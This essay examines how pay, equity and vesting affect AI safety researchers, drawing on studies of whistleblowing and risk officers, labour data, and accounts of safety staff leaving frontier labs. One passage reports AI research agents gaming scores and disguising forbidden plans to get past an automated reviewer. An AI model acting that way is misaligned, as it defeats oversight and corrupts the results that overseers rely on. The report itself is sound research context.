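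Companies in trouble also have other reasons to grant options. They are often short of cash, which options let them conserve, and they may be desperate to keep staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (2020) points out that one ordinary employee has a trivial effect on a company's value, so such grants make more sense as a way to keep staff than to make them work harder. The fall in grants after discovery also has other possible explanations. A company whose share price has just collapsed may stop offering options because nobody wants them. The accounting rule that Jochem and colleagues studied also made options less attractive to companies in general from 2005, so later grants would tend to be smaller whether or not a company had anything to hide.

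Options could keep people quiet even if managers granted them for an innocent reason, and this possibility matters more for AI laboratories because their equity grants have obvious commercial purposes. But company size could explain some of the difference between the last two rows of the table, because large companies have more employees who might report a problem and usually grant options on a smaller percentage of their shares. Morale could also contribute, if companies that grant few options treat their staff badly in other ways and so make them more likely to complain. Statistical controls can reduce these problems, but only for differences recorded in the data.

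The amounts of money also seem too small to explain the average employee's silence. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has 2,000 ordinary employees, and misreporting has raised its share price by 20%. If their options cover 6.14% of the company, the average employee has options on about $30,700 worth of shares, and the misreporting adds around $6,000 to their value. Most people would lose much more by being out of work for a year. Options might still silence a few senior people who hold far more, and those are often the people who know about the fraud. For the average employee, fear of dismissal looks like a stronger reason to keep quiet. Rajgopal himself blamed this fear for the silence of staff at Wells Fargo, the American bank where 5,300 employees were involved in a scandal.

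Posner reports that Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they cannot observe why employees did or did not speak. Sloan agrees in a published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), and adds that the evidence is puzzling in several respects. The study also has a gap that neither more data of this kind nor better controls can fill. It identifies fraud only at companies that somebody eventually accused, so if options kept a fraud from ever coming out, that company would be in the comparison group.

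The cancelled vesting periods of 2005 and 2006 could provide a better test. If unvested options keep people quiet, reports of misconduct should have increased at companies that suddenly let staff keep their options on leaving, with no similar increase at companies that left vesting alone. That pattern would be much stronger evidence than the averages in the table.

*How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that companies that paid their accountants more had better financial reports. It also describes some evidence that reports were worse where more of the accountants' pay came from bonuses and equity. Higher pay may not cause better reports, since well-run companies might both pay accountants well and keep honest books. But the pattern makes sense, because a high salary attracts competent people and gives them a reason to protect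 their professional reputation, while equity gives them a stake in the results they check. A laboratory could pay its safety staff as much as its capability researchers but give them a larger share of it in cash.

### Who exposes fraud, and what it costs them

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how every reported fraud between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets came to light. The paper's 2007 draft credits employees with revealing 19% of the frauds, more than industry regulators (16%), auditors (14%), the media (14%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator (6%). Many of the people who exposed fraud had no official duty to look for it.

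Employees learn about problems in the course of their work, whereas outsiders have to look for them. But among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost important responsibilities. These people had accused their employer of serious fraud, and their accusations became well known, so the figure doesn't measure the risk that a safety researcher takes by writing an unwelcome internal report. The sample also wouldn't include people who raised a problem quietly and got it fixed.

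Money also seemed to encourage people to report fraud. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money it recovers. The government buys much of the country's health care, so this reward is often available to health-care workers. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care and only 14% of those elsewhere. Health care may differ in other ways, such as how easily a nurse or a billing clerk can recognize a false claim. Still, if a large reward makes people more willing to speak, it is reasonable to think that a large loss makes them less willing. The comparison therefore supports the general idea behind Call and colleagues' argument, although it does not test the effect of options.

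### The standing of risk officers

Whistleblowing is a last resort. A bank's risk managers have a role closer to that of a safety team, because the bank employs them to object. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, built an index of how strong and independent this function was at large American banking groups. The index draws on several facts that a bank discloses:

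- whether it has a chief risk officer, and whether that person is a senior executive
- whether the risk officer is among the bank's five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compares with the chief executive's
- how often the board's risk committee meets, and how much banking experience its members have

Banks that scored higher for risk management before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares did better. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. A higher score also went with higher profits relative to the bank's assets.

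A cautious bank may pay its risk officer well and also avoid dangerous loans, without one causing the other. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this in their 2010 draft by comparing each bank with itself over time and allowing for how strongly the chief executive's pay depended on the share price, and the result held. But a bank's attitude to risk can change, for example when a new chief executive arrives, and this may affect both the risk officer's status and the bank's lending. The index also combines pay with other signs of status, so it can't isolate the effect of changing the risk officer's pay alone.

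Relative pay is a useful measure for AI laboratories because a bidding war can raise safety staff's pay while lowering their standing. Suppose a laboratory pays its head of safety $3 million and its best-paid capability researcher $6 million. After a year of outside offers, they earn $5 million and $25 million. The head of safety earns more than before, but only a fifth of the researcher's pay instead of half. If pay reflects whose departure the company fears most, the company now has less reason to side with the head of safety when the two disagree. Pay may be a weaker sign of status in a laboratory than in a bank, though, because the recruits with the largest packages don't always decide what to release. The power to delay a release would be more useful to a safety team than a higher place in the pay ranking.

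### From fraud to disagreement about danger

An accountant who sees invented sales in the books knows the figures are false, and a court can confirm it. A safety researcher is more likely to be worried about what a model might do after release. She may be wrong, and colleagues who have seen the same test results may honestly disagree with her. Studies of whistleblowing cover people who know of wrongdoing and have to decide whether to report it. They leave out people whose interests have already shaped what they believe, as happened to the role-players valuing a company for sale. Equity could therefore affect safety work more than it affects whistleblowing, and the effect could be harder to find in any record.

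Fraud also gives employees a reason to speak that AI safety staff usually lack, because helping to hide false accounts can lead to prison, while underestimating the danger of a new model normally breaks no law. But safety staff have less reason to fear that speaking will lower the share price. Exposing a fraud almost always lowers it, because the price depended on the false figures. Investors may ignore a warning about a model, or be glad that the company found the problem before its customers did.

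Whistleblowers' personal losses differ most between AI and other industries. An accountant who earns $90,000 and spends two years looking for work after exposing a fraud loses $180,000, nearly all of it in salary. The hypothetical AI researcher who resigned after 30 months had a salary and bonus of $460,000 and $2.7 million in unvested equity. If her employer had fired her for speaking and she had found an equally well-paid job within a month, she would have lost about $38,000 in pay and all of the equity, which would have made up almost 99% of her loss. Research on vesting is therefore a better guide to her choices than the career histories of corporate whistleblowers. The biologists and policy specialists on her team would find it harder to get a new job, so the older evidence about lost careers applies much more to them.

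## Data on pay, movement and headcount in AI safety

AI companies publish little about what they pay or how many safety researchers they employ. Pay at other employers affects how much a safety researcher would lose by leaving a laboratory, and the laboratory needs each researcher more if it has few others. Outsiders mostly rely on job advertisements, online career profiles and counts of staff listed on organisations' websites. These sources describe AI workers in general fairly well, but safety staff are hard to identify in them.

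### What job advertisements leave out

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, requires most employers to include a salary range in job advertisements, but not the bonus or equity. A hypothetical safety researcher with a $400,000 salary, a $60,000 bonus and $600,000 a year in shares would earn $1.06 million a year, but the advertisement for her job would show only the salary, which is less than two-fifths of the total. A capability researcher with the same salary and bonus but twice the equity would earn $1.66 million a year, and the advertisement for that job could be identical.

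Real advertisements have the same gap. In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus an unstated amount of equity for a head of preparedness, who would oversee its work on severe dangers from new models. That salary is less than half of what Anthropic spends on its average employee, so salary may well be the smaller part of pay at this level.

Universities, government institutes and nonprofit evaluators have no shares to give, so their advertised pay is nearly all that their staff earn. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised technical posts in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. Comparing advertised pay therefore understates how much more the laboratories pay. If a nonprofit evaluator offered the hypothetical researcher $300,000, she would appear to lose $100,000 a year by accepting, but she would actually lose $760,000.

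Two studies from 2026 analyse large numbers of job advertisements, but neither compares safety pay with capability pay. Castaneda, Bone and Stephany (2026), in *Pay and Beyond*, examined about ten million American vacancies from 2018 to 2025. They cite an earlier estimate that AI skills raise advertised pay by roughly 23%, more than a master's degree does. That would add $34,500 to a $150,000 job, far less than the packages that laboratories offer their top researchers. The premium has grown fastest at small and medium-sized companies, so an outside evaluator hiring an engineer is competing with many ordinary businesses as well as the laboratories.

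Castaneda and colleagues also looked at six benefits, including remote work and parental leave but not equity. Small companies used to offer benefits partly in place of high pay, while the largest companies tended to offer both. Since 2022 this difference has shrunk, and companies of all sizes have become more likely to offer both. This makes it harder for organisations to make up for modest salaries with pleasant working conditions, because better-paying rivals increasingly offer those too.

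The other study is by the research group Epoch AI. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the laboratories' open roles in early March by type of work. Research made up 12% of the roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%, after growing quickly over the previous year. Denain and Hutcheson warn that one listing may produce ten hires or none.

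It is therefore still unclear whether laboratories pay their safety researchers less than their capability researchers. The two groups have overlapping skills, which is a reason to expect similar salaries. Any difference is more likely to be in equity, which managers have more discretion over and outsiders can't see. Laboratories could settle the question by publishing median total pay for both groups at each level of seniority. British law already requires large employers to publish a comparable figure for men and women.

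### Movement between companies

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tracked AI workers from one employer to the next. Their data came from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and included about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. They counted a position as an AI job if its title or description contained any of 213 terms, and counted moves out of those jobs between 2010 and 2022. They kept only moves between listed companies headquartered in the same market (the United States, Europe or Southeast Asia).

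To measure how central each company was, they used PageRank, the method Google devised for ranking web pages:

PR(i) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(j) × m(j, i)/m(j)

- PR(i) is the score of company i, and N is the number of companies.
- m(j, i) is the number of AI workers who moved from company j to company i that year.
- m(j) is the number who left company j for any other company in the network.
- Σ means adding this up over every company j.

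The measure divides 85% of each company's score among the companies its leavers join, in proportion to how many join each. If a company with a score of 0.02 loses 40 people, 10 of them to one rival, the rival gains 0.85 × 0.02 × 10/40, or 0.00425. If the company's score were a hundredth as large, the same 10 hires would add a hundredth as much. The measure therefore gives more credit for hiring from companies that attract staff from other strong employers.

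AI hiring became much more concentrated. The top tenth of companies hired 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73.0% of those who moved in 2022. Li and colleagues estimate that an American company with ten times as many past AI hires as another could expect about eleven times as many new ones, compared with about nine times for other kinds of worker.

The companies at the centre nevertheless kept changing. Li and colleagues defined each year's core as the top tenth of companies by PageRank and checked how many were still in the core a year later.

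| Market | AI core still there after a year | Non-AI core still there | Outsiders entering the AI core | Outsiders entering the non-AI core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% | 4.1% | 1.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% | 7.4% | 2.8% |

Bidding wars make sense in roughly this situation, where a few companies take most of the talent but none can count on being among those few next year.

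Investors seem to notice when a company's position in the network rises sharply. Such companies were later worth about 10% more than similar companies without such a rise, but the evidence that their profits rose was much weaker. This may be because hires take years to raise profits, or because investors treat a famous recruit as a good sign whatever the recruit achieves. The second explanation would fit Adler's account of stardom better than Rosen's. Li and colleagues add that a company with improving prospects might attract both researchers and investors, without one group drawing in the other.

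These figures don't separate safety work from other AI work. Li and colleagues sort their 213 terms into six categories (general technology, predictive AI, generative AI, robotics, automation products and hardware), none of which is safety. A safety engineer whose profile mentions machine learning would probably count as an AI worker, but a biologist who assesses pathogen risks might not. The data exclude OpenAI and Anthropic because they were private companies. They also exclude moves to universities, charities and governments, and end before the pay rises of 2025.

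Adding a safety category would be of limited help, because both OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers the title "member of technical staff", whatever they work on. The data also leave out moves within a company, so a safety team could lose many of its members to capability research without any of them being recorded as having left.

### Who stays, and why people move

The best-known retention figures for individual laboratories come from the "State of Talent Report" (2025) by the venture capital firm SignalFire. It estimated that 80% of employees who joined Anthropic were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

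Anthropic's lead over OpenAI fits the idea that a reputation for safety keeps people. Fortune (2025) similarly suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted some top engineers. Equity alone does not easily explain the gap, because staff at both companies held private shares that were rising fast in value. But the companies differed in many other ways, such as size, age and how well their managers got on.

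SignalFire's figures also rely on career profiles, which people don't always keep up to date. The figures cover engineers and other staff, not just safety teams, and they predate Meta's recruiting drive in the summer of 2025. Contracts may partly explain DeepMind's rate. Fortune reported that the company was holding some researchers to clauses that barred them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, which would discourage people from leaving.

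Separate figures for safety teams would be noisy because the teams are small. In a group of 50, the difference between Anthropic's rate and OpenAI's would be six or seven people, and a single dispute with a manager could lead that many to leave.

The researchers who spoke to Axios said they wanted money, computing power, influence and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. A recruiter told Axios that they were motivated partly by money and partly by "some ego about changing the world". People have reason to mention nobler motives to a reporter, but it is easy to believe that they wanted computing power, because much of the work is impossible without it.

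If access is a large part of the attraction, it affects safety staff differently from pay. A safety researcher who joined a laboratory to study its unreleased models would not go back to a university even if it paid the same, but an outside evaluator with good access to those models could compete for her with a much lower salary. Access also gives the employer leverage over her that savings don't reduce, since even someone with $20 million can't run experiments on a secret model after being dismissed.

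Dario Amodei's reported worry about recruits who come for the money is harder to assess, because nobody outside Anthropic can see whether recent recruits are less committed than earlier ones. Retention figures for people who joined shortly before the November 2026 listing could give some indication in a few years. If these recruits leave in much larger numbers than earlier ones once their shares vest, he was probably right to worry. The figures would be weak evidence about the safety team, though, unless the company counted that team separately.

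### The drain from universities

Universities train most AI researchers and then lose many of them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* that this loss deprives society of independent criticism of AI and curiosity-driven research. They cite a 2025 study by Jurowetzki, Hain, Wirtz and Bianchini, who built a statistical model from nearly seven million papers. In this model, a researcher who was among the most cited and about five years into their career was 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than a researcher with average citations who was ten years in.

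The ratio may be less dramatic than it sounds. It compares people who differ in both age and citations, so it doesn't show how much either matters. It also implies that the veterans hardly ever move, because if their chance of moving were above 1% a year, the young stars' chance would be above 100%. If the veterans' chance is 0.05% a year, the young stars' chance is 5%, or about 23% over five years. Many people five years into an academic career are also in temporary posts and have to move somewhere. Even so, losing nearly a quarter of the most promising young researchers every five years would be serious for a field that needs them as its next professors.

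Sanders and Schneier recommend that universities raise stipends for doctoral students and pay for postdoctoral researchers, limit the growth of star professors' salaries, and compete on intellectual freedom rather than try to match the companies' pay. The biologists in Stern's study accepted lower pay for that freedom. Raising junior pay would target the group in which the 2025 study found the most movement, but doubling a postdoctoral salary of $70,000 would close only about 6% of the gap with Anthropic's average pay.

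They also argue that paying for stars rests on a misunderstanding of how science works. They cite a study of papers published between 1900 and 2011, which found that larger teams produced work with more impact. But given the superstar effect, evidence for large teams may also be a reason to pay the person in charge a great deal.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, academics at Stanford and the University of Texas, argue that AI expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower" as professors and students leave universities, and that society may lose the ability to govern what the labs build. Lab employees work with models months ahead of anything the public can use. At OpenAI, they report, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. Professors who stay at universities therefore lose touch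 with the subject as well as with former colleagues, and higher university salaries would not change that.

In July 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won the most prestigious prize in his field and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) describes this as the latest case of a star professor going to an AI company. It also reports that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs. It is hard to call Tsimerman's move a loss for AI safety, since safety experts are arguably most useful where the dangerous models are.

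Moving from a university to a company may reduce a researcher's independence, though. Tenured professors are very hard to dismiss, while an American company can dismiss most employees at any time and for almost any reason. An economist who reports that AI will destroy many jobs takes little risk at a university but perhaps more at a company that sells AI. Tiku notes that some observers worry that corporate backing distorts how such researchers approach their work. So the same move can improve a laboratory's safety research and reduce the number of experts who can contradict the laboratory without fearing for their jobs.

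Safety funders also lose people to the laboratories. Joe Carlsmith, who had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he was speaking only for himself and that he showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. This is ordinary courtesy, and there is no sign that either organisation changed the text, but an academic would rarely think of doing it.

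### How many people work on AI safety

In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a rough count of the laboratories' safety staff (Olson 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports her totals as about 373 people working full-time on safety, out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. OpenAI has around 200 of them and xAI two or three, which leaves about 170 at Anthropic and DeepMind together.

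According to a September 2025 tally of the whole field, including nonprofits, universities and government institutes, about 600 people work full-time on technical safety research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its compiler listed every relevant organisation they could find, visited the websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

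The two counts differ widely where they overlap. The 2025 tally lists 25 people at OpenAI, including policy staff, while Olson gives about 200. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff between the two counts, but most of the eightfold difference must come from different definitions of safety work. Under the definition used here, an engineer who builds filters against abusive requests belongs to a safety team, but someone interested mainly in the long-term control of AI might not count that engineer. The tally's figures for smaller organisations are also disputed. A member of one Berkeley research centre put its technical safety staff at about 18, while the tally listed 10. Someone at a Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people counted there should have been included. The tally also misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it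 that.

Olson's percentage is a poor guide to how seriously a laboratory takes safety, because it depends heavily on how many salespeople the company has. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 employees has 60 safety staff, and two years later it has 3,000 employees and 120 safety staff. The team has doubled, but its share has fallen from 6% to 4%. This is likely to be happening, because so much of the laboratories' recent hiring has been in sales. The ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers would be a better guide, but someone would have to decide which is which, and much of the work is both.

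AI safety has many applicants but too few experienced people who can run a project alone and supervise others. Training fellowships in the field expected between 2,000 and 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed the year before. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Because supervisors are scarce, organisations prefer recruits who need little supervision, which makes it harder for the fellows to gain experience.

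Extreme pay probably matters most at the senior level. When a laboratory outbids a nonprofit for its best researcher, the nonprofit also loses the person who was training its junior staff, and it can't replace that person even if it has many applicants. If the laboratory has the researcher train its own junior staff, the field as a whole loses little, but more of the next generation will have learned the work as employees of companies they might later need to criticize.

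### Whether AI agents can replace scarce staff

Laboratories are also short of alignment researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes progress in alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising ideas than people to pursue them. These researchers and others have started giving the work to AI agents.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already know how to measure, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model, tested them and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes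 on one chip.

On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. They then combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. For example, closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests gives 40% instead of 57%. They also threw out any method that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

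The agents reduced all ten problems, and their methods also worked on unseen tests and larger models. For comparison, 28 safety researchers with at least a year's experience each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven of these problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the humans. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

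The agents had an advantage because they could learn from roughly 150 attempts, whereas the humans submitted ideas without seeing how those ideas performed. Picking the best of 150 noisy results also overstates the winner's performance. Chen and colleagues accept that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers, such as those at frontier laboratories, and these are the people whose pay has risen most.

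Cost could matter more than whether the agents or the human researchers did better. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours costs $960, not counting the chips for training. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so one person costs $1,200 for eight hours. A university group or small nonprofit that could never hire a second senior researcher might be able to afford the agents.

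In another experiment, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours retraining an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on a set of behavioural audits, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This experiment is closer to what laboratories need, because they will want their current models to help align stronger ones.

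Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Mostly the agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in a few cases they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so competent people will have to keep checking their work.

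All of this concerns problems that someone had already found and built tests for, not the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell good safety research proposals from bad ones. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then rescored the proposals. The test used 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers felt confident and one proposal had clearly scored higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

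With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance or not far behind the humans. The humans are not a very reliable standard either, since they agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they talked. Perhaps nobody is much good at judging proposals. But models that do very well on other tests, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance on this one, which suggests that general ability does not guarantee good judgment about research.

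For now, agents can take over much of the measurable work, which leaves people with the unmeasured tasks that worried Bénabou and Tirole. Chen and colleagues also worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability as the remaining safety problems become harder to measure.

Automation could also change what safety researchers earn and how freely they speak. The skills of those who do routine testing may lose value, which would make it riskier for them to annoy their employer. Someone who can direct hundreds of AI agents well should earn more, by the same superstar effect that raised pay for capability research. A laboratory could do far more safety research with fewer safety researchers, which would leave fewer people able to notice and report problems.

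## Cases of safety staff leaving frontier laboratories

Headcounts can show that a safety team is shrinking, but outsiders depend on former members' resignation letters, essays and interviews to learn whether they left for money, in protest or for some other reason. If higher pay elsewhere draws safety staff away, most of those who leave should end up with employers that pay more. The table sorts some of the best-documented departures by destination. It excludes dismissals, such as those of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026.

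| Who left | From | Destination | Main reason given | Known about pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Own company (Anthropic) | Different view of how to build AI safely | Founders' shares, later worth billions |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | Own company (Safe Superintelligence) | A personally meaningful project | Founder's shares |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, 2024 | Rival (Anthropic) | Company priorities, lack of computing power | Not public |
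| John Schulman | OpenAI, 2024 | Rival (Anthropic) | More time for alignment research | Not public |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic, 2026 | Rival (OpenAI) | Urgency of preparing for severe risks | Job advertised at $555,000 plus equity |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, 2024 | Own auditing organisation (AVERI) | Independence, freedom to publish | Not public |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, 2026 | Outside evaluator (METR) | Race between companies, public kept in the dark | Not public |
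| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Outside evaluator (METR) | Safeguards and openness lagging behind AI | Not public |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, 2026 | Out of the field | A world "in peril" | Not public |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, 2026 | No new job reported | Culture of trial and error | Not public |

### The founding of Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company with several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. Amodei has since said that the group believed in building larger models but thought that size alone would not make them safe. He has also said that it is more productive to leave with people one trusts than to keep arguing against someone else's vision.

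Extreme pay can't explain these exits. No laboratory was offering researchers $100 million at the time. The founders later became billionaires, but they could hardly have counted on that, since a new company could easily have failed.

Paul Christiano, who had led a language model alignment team at OpenAI, left in early 2021 to start a nonprofit. The nonprofit's evaluation group later became METR, which Benton and Engels joined in 2026.

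Anthropic's founding also made it less risky for the safety researchers who stayed at OpenAI to speak up. If they fell out with the company, they could now go to a rival that wanted the same skills and would eventually be able to pay for them.

### Superalignment and the teams that followed it

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

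Leike explained his reasons two days later. *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, published by Popular Science, quotes him saying he had for some time disagreed with the leadership about the company's "core priorities". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had much more to do. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month.

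Other people supported the complaint about computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited several sources familiar with the team, who said that the leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that the team never came close to getting 20%. A later New Yorker investigation, summarized in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the share at 1–2%.

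The shortfall may be smaller than these two percentages suggest. OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, to be used over four years. Spread evenly, that is 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If the company's total doubled, the promise would come to 2.5% of the new total a year, not far above the reported share. But the refused requests are stronger evidence of a shortfall, because they suggest that the team wanted to run experiments and couldn't.

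More people left over the following months. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from the company in April, estimated that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) and that only about 16 remained. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up" rather than coordinating.

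Safety researchers left OpenAI much faster than its staff usually do. SignalFire estimates that 67% of the company's recruits stay for two years, which implies that about 4 people in a group of 30 would leave in eight months. Kokotajlo's figures imply that 14 did. The group was small and the count is one former employee's estimate, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. The gap is also evidence against pay as the main cause, unless rivals were bidding much harder for safety researchers than for OpenAI's other staff. Something about the safety work itself, or how the company treated it, is a more likely explanation.

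Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who left, and at least one of them publicly gave a different reason. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to Anthropic in August 2024, said he wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not why he was leaving. He left Anthropic about six months later.

OpenAI has since closed two more teams with related aims. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team when Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for that work, resigned after more than six years, the newsletter Obsolete reported. In February 2026 it disbanded its Mission Alignment team, according to the technology newsletter Platformer, as relayed by Memorandum. Joshua Achiam, who had led that team, became the company's chief futurist and left in July.

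After OpenAI's Superalignment team ended, some of the remaining researchers moved to other teams where they could do similar work, and by March 2026 Parmy Olson counted about 200 safety staff at the company. A commentary in Lawfare went further than the evidence supports when it argued that the best explanation for the team's end was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The Mission Alignment team was small, and its job was to promote OpenAI's mission to staff and the public, not to test models. When each team ended, the company lost a manager who could argue for safety without also having a product to deliver. A researcher who moves to a product team may keep the same project but have a boss who is judged on launch dates.

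### Moves between OpenAI and Anthropic

Safety staff have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic in January 2026. A few weeks later, Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic to become OpenAI's head of preparedness.

That job had been hard to keep filled. The first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work within OpenAI. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and then also stepped down. When OpenAI advertised the post in December 2025, Altman warned applicants that it would be stressful.

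The advertised salary of $555,000 is probably a poor guide to what it took to hire someone from Anthropic. The hypothetical researcher who left after 30 months would have given up $2.7 million in unvested equity, nearly five times that salary. Anyone leaving Anthropic in early 2026 also had reason to expect a stock-market listing, so OpenAI may have had to offer a large buy-out award. Scandinaro himself wrote that the risks were severe and that there was little time to prepare for them, which could be true even if he also received a generous offer.

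The role of money in Leike's move is equally unclear. He joined Anthropic two and a half years before its stock-market listing. If his pay included an ordinary equity grant, the move probably made him very rich. But OpenAI's shares were also rising quickly, and in May 2024 nobody could be sure which company would do better. A safety researcher who moves between two well-funded laboratories can be motivated by both conscience and money, so the move is weak evidence of which mattered more.

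Moving to a rival laboratory doesn't always resolve a researcher's concerns. Jeff Wu spent six years at OpenAI, where he worked on Superalignment, then joined Anthropic in 2024 and later left it too. His account comes from New York magazine's interviews with eight former laboratory employees, which 虎嗅网's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) describes in Chinese. Wu said that OpenAI played down the most extreme risks because it expected AI to bring huge benefits, whereas Anthropic emphasized the risks but portrayed its competitors as dangerous. In his view, both positions led the companies to build more powerful AI.

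### Leaving for an outside evaluator

Someone who leaves a laboratory for an outside evaluator almost certainly gives up money, so these departures are better evidence of motive than moves between laboratories.

In the essay announcing his resignation, Brundage wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He also thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry, given its financial interests, and he wanted more freedom to publish. The bias he worried about in his own judgment resembles the one that Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman found in people playing auditors. He later founded AVERI, which works on independent audits of AI companies.

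Joe Benton led a safety research team at Anthropic until late August 2026, and Josh Engels worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. In September, both announced that they were joining METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that both called for more openness about such incidents. Their announcement came days after Jacob Coxon, a capability researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a similar warning.

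In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) doesn't mention his own pay. He argues that competition makes every frontier laboratory spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He says the problem is not specific to one company, and that Anthropic's better record on serious incidents is partly luck.

If that is right, moving to another laboratory would achieve nothing. Benton favours holding AI progress at its present pace, or at least preventing it from getting much faster, but doubts that governments will act while the public can't see what happens inside the companies. He writes that a laboratory could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wants companies to disclose how quickly their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent organisations check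 their safety rules against minimum standards. He hopes METR can show that such checks are possible.

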